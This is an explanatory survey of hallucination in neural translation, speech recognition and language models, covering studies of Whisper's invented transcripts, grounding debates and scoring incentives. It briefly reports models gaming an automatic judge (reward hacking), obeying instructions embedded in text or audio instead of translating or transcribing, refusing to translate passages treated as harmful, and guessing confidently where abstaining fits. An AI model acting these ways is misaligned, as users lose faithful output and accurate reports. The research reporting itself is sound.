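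A hallucinating network can still draw on the source. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, traced the output back to the input words, using the same kind of method that had exposed the tag on the horse pictures. When the network hallucinated, the source contributed slightly more than usual, but the contribution came from a few source words, in a pattern that hardly changed from one output word to the next. The researchers caused these hallucinations by adding words, misspellings or capital letters to the source, then used the same contribution patterns to detect hallucinations in ordinary translations.

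### How often it happens

Earlier studies had reported hallucinations in 0.2% to 2% of translations of text similar to the training data. In 2022 Guerreiro and colleagues expected a rate at the low end of that range for their German–English system, because their data was cleaner. They searched about 1.3 million translations with several automatic detectors and gave 3,415 suspicious ones to professional translators, who judged 60% to be correct and 294 to be hallucinations. In one hallucination, the source sentence was a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm, and the system produced a sentence about a hotel in the city center. Because the translators saw only suspicious cases, the 294 hallucinations give a minimum rate for the whole collection, about 0.02%, rather than an estimate of the actual rate.

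A program built to estimate translation quality missed most of the hallucinations. The best warning that did not need a human translation was the average probability the network gave to its own words. Every system computes this number, but users normally never see it. When Guerreiro and colleagues had the system translate suspicious sentences ten more times and kept the best attempt, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. Most of these hallucinations arose by chance during generation, on sentences the network was able to translate.

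The rates are much higher for languages with little translated text to train on. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) tested M2M, a family of networks that translate among 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a small network derived from the largest M2M network. The table gives average rates for translation into and out of English.

| Model | Weights | Little data | Moderate data | Plentiful data |
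|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

A few languages with very bad results raise the averages in the "little data" column. For the large M2M network, the median was 2.2%. Making the network almost 30 times as large nearly eliminated hallucinations where data was plentiful, but removed only about a quarter of them where it was scarce. SMaLL100 was tiny but did much better where data was scarce. It was trained on equal amounts of data for each language direction, and the part that produces the output was smaller, which probably made it rely more on the source. Its translations were not necessarily better in other respects.

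Medical text caused no more hallucinations than Wikipedia articles. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which included billions of web sentences on many subjects. The failure that Koehn and Knowles had demonstrated with medicine and law therefore came largely from training on one kind of text, and broader data reduced it without a return to phrase tables.

The same study found that an early version of ChatGPT made different errors. It sometimes answered in the wrong language, added text or replied that a sentence could not be translated.

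### Translation by large language models

Most researchers have since switched to large language models for translation. In 2025, WMT, the conference that runs the field's main contest, had professionals mark the errors in translations from dozens of systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 pairs, even though the organizers had deliberately chosen difficult texts. Each human version was a single attempt and could contain errors, so the results do not show that machines are better than the best translators.

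Automatic scores were still a poor guide to quality. One system had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human evaluators ranked it considerably lower. The best systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

An entry from the AI company Cohere suggests how rare serious errors have become in ordinary text. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that after its first stage of training, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without major errors, as judged by another language model. To improve it further, the team had to search for hard documents. A later stage rewarded the model for scoring well with an automatic judge. This raised adequacy overall but made a few low-resource languages worse because the judge was unreliable in them, a mild case of the problem behind reward hacking.

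*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge of translation quality. On average, it ranked machine translations that people had corrected highest, and translations that people wrote from scratch around the middle. The developers say that human ratings are needed to interpret this ranking.

The errors that remain can be very hard to see. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. In one verse, a crow finds nothing tasty and flies away. GPT-5.5 changed the crow to "the crow's offspring", Claude wrote "let the best of crows depart", and Grok turned the bird into a "wind-swept one". All three versions sound like scripture, and only someone who knew Pali or had another translation would suspect an error. The paper uses the verse to illustrate errors that several models share,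 so the example does not show how common they are.

Language models can also fail in ways a dedicated translator could not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a stress test of difficult passages, includes a case in which most of the models obeyed or mishandled an instruction in the text instead of simply translating it. Other models refused to translate a passage they treated as harmful, or returned something irrelevant.

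For some languages, hallucination is still the normal result. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested language models on material that aid workers might need. When the models translated into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, or Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad, they often made up the output for an entire set of medical conversations. Some of the invented text had religious themes, and some was racist or violent. A doctor relying on these translations would have read fluent English unrelated to what the patient said.

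Errors of meaning have therefore become rarer and harder to notice in languages with plenty of data. They are still common in languages with little data, where fluent output hides them just as it did in 2017. Koehn's objection correctly described how neural translation fails, but it was not a good reason to keep the phrase-based method.

### Whether explicit rules kept the meaning better

In ARPA's tests of 1992 and 1993, SYSTRAN's rule-based translator scored higher than Candide, IBM's statistical system, for adequacy but lower for fluency. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Koehn showed that BLEU greatly underestimated a rule-based system relative to human ratings. Developers of rule-based systems therefore had good reason to complain that BLEU, the field's favorite measure, was unfair to them.

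That advantage was over early statistical systems and did not last. In Müller's ratings, the neural system matched the human translations in both adequacy and fluency on the kind of text it was trained on.

The new systems still use part of the remedy. Businesses still want fixed translations for product names and technical terms. Rule-based systems took these from dictionaries, while Cohere's researchers trained their model to follow a glossary supplied with the text. They mixed irrelevant entries into half of the training glossaries so that the model would not copy every term. The model scored 89.7 on their terminology test, compared with 68.7 for Cohere's general model built on the same foundation.

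The case for rule-based translation is now strongest for languages with too little text to train on. The conference program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a translator from Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, whose developer combined existing dictionaries and rules using Apertium, a rule-based toolkit. Another entry supplies a language model with explicit knowledge of grammar. A rule-based translator can leave a Northern Sámi word untranslated in an English sentence, so the reader at least knows to ask about it.

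## Speech recognition that invents sentences

Some speech recognizers now make the same kind of error as neural translators, writing fluent sentences unrelated to their input. Few speech researchers foresaw this. Their best-known objections, from the 1990s and early 2000s, were about how the field measured progress and how much recorded speech its methods needed.

### What the speech researchers objected to

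Researchers compare recognizers by word error rate, which counts the differences between a system's transcript and a correct one:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words the speaker said.

Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that small reductions in the error rate would not be enough to make recognizers much more capable. Developers had tuned the leading systems for years, so almost any new method would do worse at first, and researchers would drop it. Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, compared the field to someone who only walks downhill and so stops in the nearest valley, never reaching a deeper one beyond the next ridge. Bourlard (1995), in an earlier paper with the same title as the 1996 one, mentioned a successful line of work that had at first raised the error rate to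 130%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recognizer can add words that the speaker never said.

Bourlard and Morgan had worked for years on combining neural networks with hidden Markov models, the approach that took over speech recognition after 2009, so these three were not defending an old method against neural networks.

Roger Moore, of the British company 20/20 Speech, questioned the demand for ever more data. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used published results for recognizers that transcribed broadcast news after training on between ten minutes and 140 hours of speech. Each tenfold increase in training data lowered the error rate by roughly the same number of points. In one set of results, the rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours to 21.0% with 140 hours, or about 4.3 points per tenfold increase. Extending that line gives

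error rate = 21.0 − 4.3 × log₁₀(hours / 140),

which reaches zero at about 10 million hours. Moore's estimates ran from 3 million to 10 million hours using one study, and from 600,000 to 800,000 using another. By his reckoning, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000, so a recognizer would need 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. He concluded that more data alone would not bring recognizers up to human performance, and that the field needed a "change in approach".

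The extrapolation was rough. In the second study, the error rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly. A line through its results for 1 hour and 123 hours of hand-transcribed speech would reach zero at about 35,000 hours, so Moore's much higher figure depends on the later, flatter part of the curve. The extrapolation also ran to an error rate of zero, which people do not achieve.

Moore predicted that recognizers would need far more speech than people do. A second common complaint was that they worked badly in unfamiliar conditions, such as with background noise or new accents. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on carefully read speech without background noise. Both complaints came from experience with the older recognizers, so neither was a reason to prefer those recognizers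 to neural networks.

Nobody clearly predicted a third problem, that recognizers would make errors no human listener would make. Hermansky and Morgan came closest when they wondered how the field would have developed if, from the 1950s on, researchers had worked as hard on rejecting non-speech sounds as on choosing the right word.

### What Whisper learned from 680,000 hours

OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, tested Moore's prediction. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, an amount within the lower of Moore's two ranges (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). About 438,000 hours were English speech with English text. The rest was speech in other languages, with either a transcript or an English translation. They filtered out transcripts that seemed to come from other speech recognizers,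 for example because they contained no commas.

Whisper is a transformer that works much like a neural translator, except that its input is up to 30 seconds of sound. An encoder processes the sound, and a decoder generates the transcript.

Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on speech collections it had not trained on. They compared it with a version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0 network that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of people reading books aloud. The table gives word error rates.

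| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear readings | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Common Voice, sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard, telephone conversations | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL, interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| AMI, meetings recorded by a distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Whisper and the system it was compared with did equally well on LibriSpeech's clear readings, but Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average on other recordings. CLIP had shown the same pattern on photographs. Both speech systems are neural networks, so the comparison shows the value of varied training data, not an advantage of neural networks over older methods. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, professional transcribers working without a computer's help had an error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower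 than Whisper's.

Whisper also performed well in noise. When Radford and colleagues added loud pub noise, it did better than all 14 systems they compared it with, though many of those had beaten it on clean recordings. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared recognizers with native British listeners, using sentences in which earlier words gave little clue to later ones. A newer version, Whisper large-v3, beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it equaled them. For English, larger models and more data mostly overcame the objection about noise.

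Moore was right about how much data the approach would need. According to *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the University of Zurich's announcement of these results, large-v3 was trained on over 500 years of nonstop speech. That is more than 4 million hours, or over 400 times what Moore's ten-year-old has heard. He was wrong to think this ruled out the approach, because the internet supplied the recordings.

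His figures came close partly by luck. Whisper was a different kind of recognizer from the ones he studied, and its error rate did not follow his line to zero. In Radford and colleagues' experiments with a medium-sized model, average errors on English fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours of training data to 10.9% with 54,486, but only to 9.9% with the full 680,000. Across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's training data, so languages with few recordings remain far behind.

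### Accents

More data has helped less reliably with accents. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial recognizers got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites this result. Many such errors come from particular sounds. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives examples such as "cot" for "caught" and "neck" for "next".

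*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the gap in error rates between accents was narrowing in newer systems. The researchers ran 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers, to 26, for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the latest models widened it again.

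Some newer systems were much worse than older ones. On simple English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS, designed to cover over a thousand languages, had a word error rate 65 percentage points higher than an earlier version of Whisper. Metzger and colleagues deliberately chose the worst-served accents, so their figures overstate the typical gap. They also explain that developers could miss such a decline because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports used recordings meant to cover a range of accents.

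Training on the right recordings can greatly reduce errors. TRIDENT cites work on Jamaican Patois in which the large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89%, while a smaller version with extra training on Patois had a rate of 30%. TRIDENT concludes that data matters more than model size for such varieties, but the formula it quotes gives almost the same benefit for each, with errors falling by about 17% when the data doubles and about 16% when the model size doubles.

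### Sentences that nobody said

Radford and colleagues noticed in 2022 that larger models made steadily fewer hearing errors, such as confusing similar-sounding words. The errors that remained in long recordings were harder to fix and "decidedly non-human". Whisper sometimes repeated itself in a loop, skipped the first or last words, or wrote a transcript entirely unrelated to the audio.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large outside test for such inventions. The researchers gave Whisper 13,140 recordings, averaging ten seconds, in which 437 people answered interview questions, described pictures or retold fairy tales. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because the inventions tended to change from one attempt to the next, the researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice in spring 2023 and checked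 the differences by hand. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper transcribed roughly those words, then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" on the first attempt and a different recipe on the second.

The researchers found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, since this method misses any invented text that was the same both times. They judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful. Some described violence that the speaker had not mentioned, some contained made-up names or illnesses, and others included thanks to viewers for watching or a website address.

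Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. On average, 41% of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the other speakers. A statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other differences also linked silence to invention, though not very strongly. In that model, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.3.

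When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of them. Recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented none, and the team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, which favored the other recognizers.

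### Why the decoder invents text

A recognizer based on a hidden Markov model looks for the words W that make

p(X | W) × p(W)

as large as possible, where X is the recorded sound. The first factor measures how well the words account for the sound, slice by slice, and the second how common the word sequence is. Every word has to account for some slices, so an extra sentence about mixing bowls would score badly unless the sound happened to fit it. Such a recognizer can mistake a cough for a word, but its errors tend to be local. Someone who reads "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins".

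Like a neural translator, Whisper's decoder does not have to account for its input in this way. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that when the recording contains little usable information, the decoder falls back on what it has learned about how text usually continues.

Whisper has a marker for "no speech", and its training data included some silent segments. Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone was not enough to identify silence, so they combined it with a check on the probability the decoder assigned to its text. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program companies use to run such models, does not offer these checks.

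### Invented text in current systems

Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on clips with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of faint background noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the rate is 100% for all three, and such differences in counting help explain why published figures vary so much. These rates do not apply to ordinary dictation, which contains speech.

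Real conversations give a better idea of everyday use. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading recognizers on recordings of companies' earnings calls and had people label the inventions in 3,611 clips. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. Three were NVIDIA systems unrelated to Whisper, so the problem was not specific to OpenAI. These rates are far above normal because the researchers picked the clips on which the systems disagreed most. But even if large-v3 had invented nothing in the other clips, its rate for the whole collection of 57,390 would be about 1.5%. Many inventions were harmless words such as "okay", but an automatic judge rated more than a quarter of each system's inventions as seriously changing the meaning.

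Newer recognizers attach an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two of them and found that they rarely invented text on recordings from the European Parliament, but did so at rates of up to 20% on noisier telephone calls. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) collects cases of new kinds of failure, in which such systems translated the speech or obeyed a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

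In medicine, an invented sentence could become part of a patient's record. Koenecke and colleagues warn that an automatic note could list drugs nobody prescribed, and Healthcare Brew (2024) reports concern that errors could distort assessments of patients with speech difficulties. These are warnings, not counts of errors in medical records.

Word error rate is poorly suited to finding this fault. Its formula divides by zero when a clip contains no speech, so tests that rely on it have to leave such clips out. Barański and colleagues also found invented text in transcripts with error rates as low as 6.25%. Bourlard and his co-authors had complained that the field paid too much attention to word error rate because they were worried about lost innovation, but the measure also hid a new kind of error.

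Developers can reduce invented text, but crude methods make recognizers miss real speech. One version of Whisper, retrained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's near-silent clips. But it recognized just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both audio without speech and short spoken phrases, including recordings of a synthetic voice saying "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recognized 82.7% of the phrases, but it still invented text for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without speech.

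Returning to the older design would prevent most invented sentences but make transcription much less accurate. Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper works on unfamiliar recordings partly because of its strong decoder, the same component that generates sentences when nobody is speaking.

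## Whether text alone can teach meaning, and why language models state falsehoods

A language model trained only on text has no contact with the things its words are about, whereas even a speech recognizer that invents sentences has a recording to work from. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that such a language model therefore cannot learn what words mean. The evidence is weaker for the separate claim that chatbots make false statements because they lack grounding, the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about.

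### The octopus on the cable

The argument starts from definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by saying something, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open. Meaning is the relation between the two, which Bender and Koller write as

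M ⊆ E × I.

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is the set of all pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i.

They defined a language model as any system that learns only by predicting text. Its training data contains many expressions but no intents, so nothing in the data shows which intent goes with which expression. They concluded that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning", and that more text would not help.

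They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similar messages, and A may well be satisfied, since she supplies the meaning herself. Later a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus does not know what "bear" or "stick" refers to and cannot send anything useful. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it generated "You're not going to get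 away with this!"

An earlier version of the argument is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by rule, and that he proposed combining them with neural networks to connect the basic symbols to perception. The objection therefore applied first to the older methods. A rule-based translator's dictionary linked words to other words, and a phrase table linked phrases to other phrases, so neither had more contact with the world than GPT-2.

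### Replies about what meaning requires

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, the way its concept relates to other concepts, rather than in the things the word refers to. Nobody can point to an object called "justice", and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet both terms have meaning. A postage stamp could be a barcode or, among intelligent ants, a scent, and it would still be a stamp because of its connection to paying, letters and delivery. People's writing reflects these relations, so a model that predicts text well may learn many of them.

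This reply weakens Bender and Koller's argument less than it seems to, because they allow intents to concern abstract or imaginary worlds as well as visible objects. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even a theory that bases meaning on inference needs some interaction with the world. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a text-only model has part of the meaning of its words but could not identify a coconut by sight.

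A different reply concerns reference. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student named Luke who reads one false sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano and texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which was actually Kurt Gödel's result. Luke has never met Peano and knows nothing true about him beyond his name. His message is still about Peano, whereas the same sentence traced in the sand by ants, by chance, would not be about anyone. Luke's message refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

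A language model learns from text with the same history as Luke's sentence, so its words may inherit their reference too. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, because it depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community, which they leave open. They also note that Bender and Koller asked a different question, which was whether a model can learn how words and things are related. A model's words might refer to things even if it has not learned this. The octopus's word "coconut" would then refer to coconuts, but the octopus would be no better at building a catapult.

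Their example is awkward for anyone who says both that chatbots' words are meaningless and that chatbots state falsehoods. Luke's message is false only because it is about Peano. A sentence that refers to nothing is not false in the same way, although a critic can answer that readers supply the meaning and are then misled by it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some nontrivial sense. It also describes Brown University researcher Ellie Pavlick's view that the field should settle the question by examining what models represent internally, rather than by thought experiments alone.

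### A game board and a color chart

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested a model on the board game Othello, a setting simple enough to check. Two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The researchers trained a small GPT model on 20 million random games, written as lists of moves such as "C4". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

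The model had not simply memorized games. When the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained model, so most of the information came from training.

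The researchers then altered the model's internal numbers until the probe read one disc differently, and checked which moves the model now treated as legal. If the model did not use its internal board, its predictions would still fit the old position, averaging 2.68 errors against the new one. Its predictions instead averaged 0.12 errors. The alteration worked even for positions that cannot arise in a legal game. The model was therefore using the board that the probe had found to predict moves.

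Later researchers strengthened the result. The first probe had to be nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a simpler, linear probe could also recover the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported that, without supervision, they could match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

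These experiments count against one of Bender and Koller's supporting claims, that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies because people always have something new to say. The Othello model handled games it had never seen by computing the position. However, the list of moves fully determines an Othello position, whereas very little of the world can be inferred from what people write about it. The moves also don't express anyone's intent, so the experiments provide little evidence about meaning as Bender and Koller defined it.

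In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how similarly language models represent 18 common color words with how similar the colors look to people. Their measure is 1 if both rank the pairs of colors in the same order from most to least alike, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. BERT scored up to 0.26 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences, while a table of which words tend to occur near each other scored up to 0.17.

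Text carries some of the structure of color vision. The match is loose, and crude word counts capture part of it, but Abdou and colleagues found a closer match in larger models. A model can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow without learning which patch is orange. But Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Roma Patel and Pavlick in which a few labeled examples were enough to match a language model's color words to actual colors, so text may leave out only a small part in this case.

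### Predictions and definitions

Bender and Koller made their argument easier to test with a second thought experiment, in which a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub and must then run a program and give its output. They thought this was impossible because the programs alone do not include information on how to execute them. When colleagues pointed out that GitHub also contains unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, Bender and Koller agreed that a model might learn from these but called them partial grounding.

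They made the same exception for captioned photographs and for exercises in which people labeled how two sentences are related. Ordinary training text is full of such material. Developers also train current chatbots on images, on people's ratings of answers and on whether programs pass their tests. The claim about pure form may therefore be correct without applying to any chatbot in use.

Bender and Koller conceded that a translation system trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict them if it became as accurate as one trained on translated sentences. They added that such a result might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Because the same reply could be made about any task, success at a task can never refute their claim that text alone cannot teach meaning. The octopus story no longer holds as a prediction about behavior, since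 chatbots now readily suggest ways to turn sticks into a weapon. The question of what deserves the name "meaning" is still open, and experiments alone may not settle it.

### Facts that appear only once

People who understand a language can still state falsehoods in it. Bender and Koller warned against confusing intent with truth, because speakers can be mistaken or lie. Their examples of failure are empty or useless replies, and they did not specifically predict confident, detailed falsehoods.

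Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains such errors without using the idea of meaning. It begins with the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to become an assistant.

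Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort them into valid and invalid, by accepting those above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − small corrections.

Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can only learn the ones in its training text.

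Suppose a base model learns from 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A rule from the 1950s, which goes back to Alan Turing, takes the share of items seen exactly once as an estimate of how often the next item will be new. About 20% of further questions about birthdays will then concern people the model has never read about. It has to guess, and a guess is right about once in 365 times. The full result is

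rate of false statements ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, w is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. With s = 0.20, w = 364, N = 100 million and δ near zero, the rate is at least 18%.

The calculation assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Errors in real text should raise the rate. The floor also depends on δ being small, which ordinary training on text encourages. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. The floor therefore applies to base models and does not make falsehoods inevitable in the finished assistant.

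The proof does not depend on transformers or neural networks, and it implies more errors for older language models. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time.

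### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers train the base model further, partly to make it admit what it does not know. Kalai and colleagues think this works less well than it could because of how the field scores its tests. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

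points from answering. This is above zero only if p is above 50%, so below that the model should abstain. If wrong answers cost nothing, the expected score is simply p, and even a wild guess beats an honest "I don't know". In general, with a penalty of L points, answering pays only when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know 60 of the answers. On the other 40, where a guess has a 25% chance of being right, one model abstains and the other guesses.

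| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Most published rankings use the first row. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed this effect in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

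Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, the remedy improved the score at every penalty they tried.

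The experiment supports their account of the incentives, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers' pursuit of high test scores. Stating the rule was also not enough on its own. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

### Rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests specialized knowledge in fields such as law and health. It gives one point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 out of 100. It got 79% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

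When Fable 5.2 did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time (12 out of 21). Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a much lower rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%. A model can get a low rate by often declining to answer, even if it knows little.

The best choice of model depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 9, Fable 5.2's results would be worth 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, and a user would be better off with a model that never answered. The test instructions mentioned no such penalty, and the model might have answered differently if they had. The questions are deliberately hard, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

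Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, it reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 67 understates the improvement.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. Its six main models made up a meaning for such a concept 33.4% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. When asked directly whether the concept existed, the six models were wrong only 16.2% of the time. Models that declined to answer more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these figures do not describe the leading systems of late 2026.

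### Whether grounding would prevent falsehoods

Counting wrong answers cannot show why models give them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer marked wrong may even be valid but missing from the answer key. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take hallucinations as a sign that models handle new combinations of meaning less robustly than new combinations of grammar. This describes the errors but does not explain them. The missing-grounding explanation and Kalai's statistical one both predict confident errors, but they differ on where the errors should occur and what should prevent them.

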